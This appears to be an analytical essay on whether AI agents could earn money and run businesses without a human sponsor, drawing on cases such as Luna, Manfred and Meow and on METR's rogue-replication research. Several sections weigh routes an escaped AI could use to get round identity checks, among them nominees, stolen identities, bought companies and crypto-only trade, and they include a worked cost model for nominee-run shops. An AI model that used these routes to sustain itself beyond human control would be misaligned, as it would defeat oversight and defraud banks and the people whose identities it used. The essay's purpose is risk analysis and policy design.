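The likely reason an agent can use a bank account but can't join a forum is that Andon opened the bank account, so Luna never had to go through the bank's identity check. Signing up for a new account can be harder for an agent than using an existing one, even if the existing one is far more valuable.

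When Luna gets stuck, it asks "the Board", which presumably means people at Andon. Luna's post was a reply to sceptics on Hacker News, one of whom had asked for logs showing which decisions humans made and which the AI made. Luna gave examples instead. Without the logs, it is hard to know how often the Board steps in, and an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence.

In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself, and acted only after a reminder. The shop's workers, like the baristas, are formally Andon's employees (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Luna could dismiss the worker only because Andon had given it that authority.

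The shop was also losing money fast and had no customers during the September visit, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Manfred and the "zero-human company"

ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a company called Aineko LLC.

ClawBank's claims go much further than Andon's. Its developer, Justice Conder, calls the result a "zero-human company". The boldest version, in BlockEden.xyz's company blog post *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), is that no human signed the founding documents, made the phone calls or typed the answers into the IRS's website. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* more carefully treats the achievement as a claim. Conder says only that it is the first case "to the company's knowledge".

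JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited a registration in Ohio and said that Manfred had acted without direct instruction to form a company. TradeBytes (2026) adds that the agent holds an insured US bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

| Claim | Evidence offered | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Manfred formed a company | ClawBank cites an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC | Who answers for the signature, and who the members are |
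| Nobody directly told it to | ClawBank's word | What ClawBank had built and prompted the agent to do |
| The IRS issued a tax number | Statements from ClawBank and the agent | Which human the application named as responsible party |
| A bank opened an insured account | Statements from ClawBank and the agent | Whose identity the bank verified |

Anyone can look up a state registration, so there is little reason to doubt that the company exists. The other claims depend more on ClawBank's word, and even if they are all true, they don't show that no human is behind the company.

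Manfred's tax number suggests that a real person is listed as its responsible party. If Manfred applied online, as BlockEden.xyz's version implies, it must have entered that person's name and tax number. The person probably agreed to this, since a project that had used a stolen identity would be unlikely to announce the result.

If the person named on Manfred's application can control the company and its funds, Aineko LLC has a human in charge and isn't "zero-human." If not, the application named someone who didn't qualify.

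The bank account raises the same question, because the bank would also have needed the name of somebody in charge. Alternatively, the account may belong to ClawBank or another business that had already passed the bank's checks. The account's insurance doesn't show who owns it, since deposit insurance doesn't depend on who types the instructions.

Even if no human signed anything by hand, the law would probably treat Manfred's filing as the act of whoever set it running. The claim that nobody directly told Manfred to form a company also needs some caution. ClawBank had given the agent the means to form one and named it after a fictional inventor, so it may have needed little prompting.

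The company needed Ohio to accept its registration, although the agent wrote on X, "I do not need permission to exist." Ohio's legislature has been considering the bill that would void any appointment of an AI as a company's manager.

### Where Meow's customers come in

Meow sells much the same package as Manfred's (a company, a tax number and a bank account) but doesn't claim to have removed the human. Meow's *Form a business and bank account with your AI agent* tells customers to start by pasting a short prompt into Claude or another agent. Meow isn't a bank. Grasshopper Bank provides the accounts, so the law requires Grasshopper to identify the customer.

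Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, apparently written by an investor in Meow, concedes that the Federal Reserve is unlikely to recognise agents as financial actors in their own right any time soon. Instead, the agent signs up for the account and runs it on a customer's behalf.

The customer may have very little to do during sign-up. US banks can accept a photocopy of an owner's identity document, so an agent that already had one could upload it without involving the owner. Meow or Grasshopper could ask for more, such as a live selfie, and the owner would then have to take part.

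In all of Archetype's examples of what the agent can do afterwards, the customer first instructs it to do something, such as wire $12,000 to a supplier or create a card with a $500 monthly limit. The agent can also upload the company's Form W-9, but the taxpayer has to certify the form under penalties of perjury.

Arvanaghi also recommends the service to founders abroad who want a US company, and lists the Cayman Islands, Panama and Singapore among the places Meow supports. The owner's documents probably matter more for these customers, because the bank is less likely to find the owner in American credit records.

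If somebody at ClawBank supplied the identity behind Aineko LLC, that company differs from a Meow customer's mainly in its publicity.

### Four runs that earned nothing

Andon, ClawBank and Meow all set out to help their agents. An AI system acting without permission wouldn't have that help and might have to earn its own money. A trial described in connection with METR's 2026 risk report is closer to that situation in one respect, because its agents were told to make money. They had $5,000 and four days, and none of the four runs earned anything.

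The result doesn't show whether identity checks or poor judgement was to blame. An agent that couldn't open a seller account would earn nothing, and so would one that opened an account and offered something nobody wanted. To identify the cause, we would need to know which accounts the agents tried to open, what each site asked for and whether a human had set up any accounts in advance.

Four days is also a short time to start a business, and many honest human founders would have earned nothing in that time either. Amazon's identity check can take three working days after a video call, and an app developer can wait 28 days for a D-U-N-S number.

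The trial also had only four runs. An agent with a one-in-five chance of earning something in each run would still fail in all four about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). So the trial is fairly good evidence that the agent doesn't succeed nearly every time, but weak evidence that it doesn't succeed occasionally. Occasional success matters because an escaped system that could make many attempts might need to succeed only once.

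Andon's trials are more informative about judgement because they have gone on for months and other people have visited. Andon also reported its agent's embarrassing mistakes, which makes its account more believable than ClawBank's. But Andon chose what to publish and benefits from the attention.

Evidence about judgement also goes out of date quickly. Developers have released stronger models since Andon switched Mona to GPT-5.5, and a stronger model might order fewer eggs and meet its suppliers' deadlines. However competent it was, it still couldn't get a BankID, because only a person can get one.

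The same kind of trial would be hard to run without a sponsor. Researchers would have to let an agent give a false identity to a real bank or marketplace, which could be a crime. If they asked the firm's permission first, its staff might check applicants more carefully than usual. A bank could avoid both problems by testing its own sign-up process with invented customers, without warning the staff who review applications, and counting how many got an account.

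## Substitutes for a willing human, and which checks are weakening

Banks, card processors and marketplaces would want to know which human was behind a business run by an AI agent with no sponsor. The agent could use a name that somebody lends it, a stolen or invented identity, or an account or company that another person has already taken through the checks. It could also choose a business that avoids the checks, for example by taking only cryptocurrency. Human criminals already use all four methods, so most of the evidence on how well they work comes from ordinary fraud.

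### A lent name

An agent might pay somebody to act as director or account holder, or trick them into it. That person could sign the tax return and pass almost every identity check Notebook LLC faces, including a live video call. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* reasons that an agent able to pay a person to buy it hardware could also pay one to open an account, and use that person as a legal and financial shield.

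This shield is unreliable. The bank takes instructions from the person named on the account, so a nominee could keep the money, and the agent could hardly go to the police. The yearly tax bill is most likely to expose the arrangement, unless the agent gives the nominee the money to pay it.

The closest official figures concern *money mules*, people who move criminal money for somebody else, often through their own accounts. Members of Cifas, a British fraud-prevention service, recorded more than 22,000 such cases in a shared database in 2025, according to Biometric Update. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* reports more than 13,000 in the first half of 2026, up 69% on a year earlier, with people under 30 accounting for 57% of these cases.

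The 69% rise looks less dramatic when 2025 is split into halves. It implies about 7,700 cases in the first half, which would leave about 14,300 for the second. If the two reports count the same thing, cases have fallen slightly since the second half of 2025. Better detection and a filing category introduced that year explain some of the earlier jump.

Letting money pass through an account is a smaller favour than becoming a director, but judging by these numbers, willing people don't seem very hard to find. Punishing them may be harder, since Britain's first three convictions under its new identity rules concerned directors who hadn't verified their identities rather than people who had lent their names.

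### A stolen or invented identity

A false identity has to get through the sign-up checks at the bank, payment processor, marketplace and app store. It is more likely to fail when a firm requires a live check. An invented identity also lacks the tax and credit records that many firms look for. A stolen one has them, but the victim may complain once the IRS asks about the income.

Generative AI has made forgery cheaper. In November 2024, FinCEN (2024) warned banks about *deepfakes*, realistic but fake images, video, audio and documents. It had seen an increase in suspicious activity reports about them, which described criminals using generative AI to get past identity checks and open accounts for moving money (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2024).

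Identity fraud is now the largest category in the British database. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports nearly 130,000 identity fraud cases in the first half of the year, up 9%, out of more than 220,000 fraud-risk cases. Many of these attempts presumably failed, since Cifas credits its members with preventing £2.4 billion in losses in 2025. Much of the fraud involves consumer products such as payment cards, so the figures don't show how often a false identity gets through the checks on a business account.

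In *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of simulated tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), every AI model tested failed a simple identity check. AISI concluded that models would face "significant barriers" to using traditional finance without human helpers. But it expected rapid improvement, because better image generators had come out after the test.

That failure is too old to offer much reassurance. AISI later reported that the best models' success rate on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations had risen from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Those 11 cover areas such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it, so the 60% isn't a pass rate for identity checks. Passing in the simulation also wouldn't show that a model could fool a real bank, which can check the applicant's records and monitor the account afterwards.

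### An account or company that changes hands

A buyer who quietly takes over Notebook LLC avoids its one-time checks, and so does a thief who steals the founder's password. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports a record of more than 444,000 cases in 2025, 72% of them identity fraud or the takeover of existing accounts.

The theft of an account is easier to notice than a sale, because the real owner will want the account back. But a buyer inherits the company's debts and any listing on MATCH, the card industry's database of terminated merchants. The seller's tax forms may still reveal the sale.

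People often buy *shell companies*, which exist on paper but do little or no business. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that an agent inside a shell company or trust would still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. This is true of a Delaware corporation and of any company that wants a US bank account, but a Delaware LLC itself needs no human owner or manager.

### A business that takes only cryptocurrency

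A crypto wallet works without an identity check. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) argues that this makes agents with wallets unusually hard to stop. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, but on most blockchains (the shared ledgers that record crypto payments) no single authority can do either.

Their best-known example is Terminal of Truths, an AI agent whose wallet held a joke cryptocurrency called $GOAT. The agent promoted the coin online, and the value of its holdings rose to more than $1 million. People had given the agent the wallet and told it about the coin. Few businesses can rely on a speculative craze. Still, the agent's holdings reached that value without anyone having to verify its identity.

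*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent economically self-sustaining when its expected revenue at least equals the combined cost of running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, payment fees and failed attempts. The paper cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It also cites a model that can cost as little as $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would have about $32 a week left for everything else.

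The example is generous because it combines figures from two different systems. The blog income also came through an online platform, and platforms generally ask payees to identify themselves. Qu and colleagues accept that even an agent with money can still depend on a host or an account that requires identification. But some sellers of AI models and cloud computing take cryptocurrency, so an agent that sold digital services and bought only computing might rarely need a bank.

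Notebook LLC couldn't work this way, since its marketplace and card customers pay in dollars. Even its software licences would be harder to sell, because customers who pay in cryptocurrency have no card issuer to refund them and so have good reason not to buy from an anonymous shop.

The identity checks tend to return when somebody converts cryptocurrency to ordinary money, although exchanges vary in how strictly they apply them. Companies that issue *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value such as one dollar, can freeze them. Pearson describes wealth held outside the legal system as "trapped", because its holder can't use it to buy property or enforce a contract. Marino and Juels point out that people increasingly spend stablecoins directly, without visiting an exchange, so this wealth may be getting easier to use. The payments are usually public, and investigators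 can follow them before they know who made them.

### Whether such a business could last

METR uses the term *rogue replication* for AI systems that can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade shutdown. In 2024 it argued that a lack of legal legitimacy would not be a decisive barrier to such systems acquiring revenue. The British fraud figures partly support this, since many people evidently get money through accounts they have no right to use. But an AI system that depended on its income would have to keep replacing the accounts it lost.

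Suppose an agent runs 12 small online shops, each under the name of a different nominee, who costs $500. Each shop clears $400 a month before that fee, so the 12 bring in $57,600 a year. If firms close a shop after three months on average, the agent must open four a month to keep 12 running, which takes 48 nominees a year and costs $24,000. If firms close each shop after one month, it needs 144 nominees at a cost of $72,000, and it loses money.

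These numbers are invented, but they show that closing false businesses sooner can be enough, even if the checks don't stop every one. Each closure can also put a nominee on the MATCH list, and any of the 144 might talk to the police. If the processor has imposed a reserve, the agent could also lose some of its takings.

Qu and colleagues describe survival as a similar race, in which an agent persists if it can start new copies of itself faster than others take them down. Copying software is easy, so an agent could win that race and still run out of people willing to lend their names. An agent that steals instead of trading needs each account for less time, so the sums above would hinder it less.

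METR's later work is mostly about agents' competence. In late 2025 it judged that agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to be able to acquire, maintain and defend enough resources for rogue replication. It expected that hiding from police and fraud teams would require much more reliability, and noted that agents did worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. This is compatible with the 2024 argument, because an agent could fail for lack of skill even if legal status were no obstacle.

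The forecast ran only to April 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but not highly robust ones, and METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. The case that an agent's false businesses would stay small should therefore rest on the trail such businesses leave rather than on agents being clumsy, because a more capable agent would still need customers, suppliers and people to sign for it.

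### Which way each check is moving

| Check | Direction | Reason | Substitute it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK directors and controllers | Stricter | Identity checks since November 2025, with more roles to follow | False identity |
| Android developers | Stricter | Four countries now, every country from January 2027 | False identity |
| EU marketplaces | Stricter | AliExpress has promised more robust checks; the law is the same | False identity |
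| New card merchants | Stricter | Mastercard requires website scans and faster investigations | Lent name |
| EU banks' customer files | Stricter from July 2027 | Updates at least every one or five years | Company that changes hands |
| Tax reports on crypto | Stricter | US brokers now report sales, and the first EU reports are due in 2027 | Cryptocurrency |
| US company ownership reports | Looser | FinCEN made the domestic exemption permanent in August 2026 | Company that changes hands |
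| Repeat ownership checks at US banks | Looser | FinCEN ended the automatic repeat in February 2026 | Company that changes hands |
| Details collected by US banks | Looser | Banks can use pre-filled information and partial tax numbers | False identity |
| Sign-up by agents | Looser | Cloudflare, Meow and others let agents do the paperwork | Lent name |
| IRS responsible party | Unchanged | An individual since 2019, with little checking | False identity |
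| US marketplace sellers | Unchanged | Same law, with a first enforcement case in 2025 | False identity |
| Delaware LLC formation | Unchanged | The state still doesn't ask who owns the company | Company that changes hands |
| Signature on a tax return | Unchanged | The signer still swears that it is true | Lent name |

Most of the checks that have become stricter verify that somebody is real. Google, Mastercard and the marketplaces deal with the consequences when a seller or developer turns out to be fake, so they have their own reasons to tighten these checks. The United States has mainly loosened checks on who owns a company. Those checks take every business some time and largely benefit investigators, so the firms that carry them out have little reason to defend them.

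False identities are therefore getting harder to use in many places, although forgeries are also improving. It is getting easier to sell an American company quietly. Nothing in the table makes it much harder to borrow the name of someone with a clean record.

Cloudflare and Meow have removed the typing from sign-up but kept the identity checks, so an agent with no human behind it gains little directly. However, Cloudflare accepts Stripe's confirmation of a user's identity, so one identity that gets past Stripe can also work for other services. An agent that does all the paperwork can also run more businesses under one lent name. This makes limits per person more valuable, such as Apple's rule that a verified identity can belong to only one account.

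A bigger change may come from governments that want this kind of business. Pearson reports that President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed in mid-2026 to let AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. Such a company would need no human owner in Argentina, but it would still have to name a human in charge to open an account at an American bank.

### Tying an agent to a person

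American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* describes digital tokens from Visa and Mastercard that let an agent pay without seeing the customer's card details. Each token covers only what the customer authorised. Stripe, Klarna and Affirm support the system, and all of them would earn money from agents' purchases. The tokens should help settle disputes over whether a customer approved a purchase, but they identify only the buyer's side of the sale, not who runs the shop.

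Others want firms to check agents as banks check customers, which *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls "Know Your Agent". A firm would ask who operates an agent, what legal person ultimately stands behind it, what it can do and which instruction led to each action. The firm would keep monitoring the agent, because an agent can change its tools or the model it runs on. These records would make it much easier to reconstruct what went wrong. But a company is a legal person, so a firm could record Notebook LLC as the legal person behind the agent without identifying a human.

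In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "A-corp", a company that AI agents run but identifiable humans must own. It would hold a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. Before accepting an order for 1,000 notebooks, a printing firm could check that it came from the company, and a court could trace the order to the owners. The three scholars say voluntary adoption would not be enough.

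An A-corp resembles Knobel's proposal for a verified, liable human in every company and has the same weakness, because the registered owner could be a nominee. Pearson raises the separate problem that an agent that has escaped or outlived its owner has no human to register. She expects registration to catch mainly agents that were already fairly law-abiding.

Pearson still thinks a registry is worthwhile, because it could make unregistered agents hard to run. She quotes Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who compares an unregistered agent, which every law-abiding provider could refuse to serve, to a ship with no nationality. Pearson would start with the companies that sell computing power, since no agent can run without it. Some providers would ignore the rule, and some agents would use stolen credentials or privately owned machines. A registry would also burden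 the many honest people who run agents at home.

The proposal would help most against agents that nobody meant to leave running on their own, such as one whose owner has died. Their registrations would lapse if a human had to renew them in person, because they would have no nominee ready to do it. To work against an agent that hires people, a registry would need to limit how many agents one person could register and impose a penalty large enough to matter to that person.

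Marino and Juels suggest checking for a human at payment instead. Stablecoin issuers, which can already freeze funds, could require biometric proof that a person had approved any unusual-looking transaction. This would reach some businesses that avoid banks altogether. But Marino and Juels warn that an agent might persuade people to approve whatever transactions it showed them, and a nominee might approve them for a fee.
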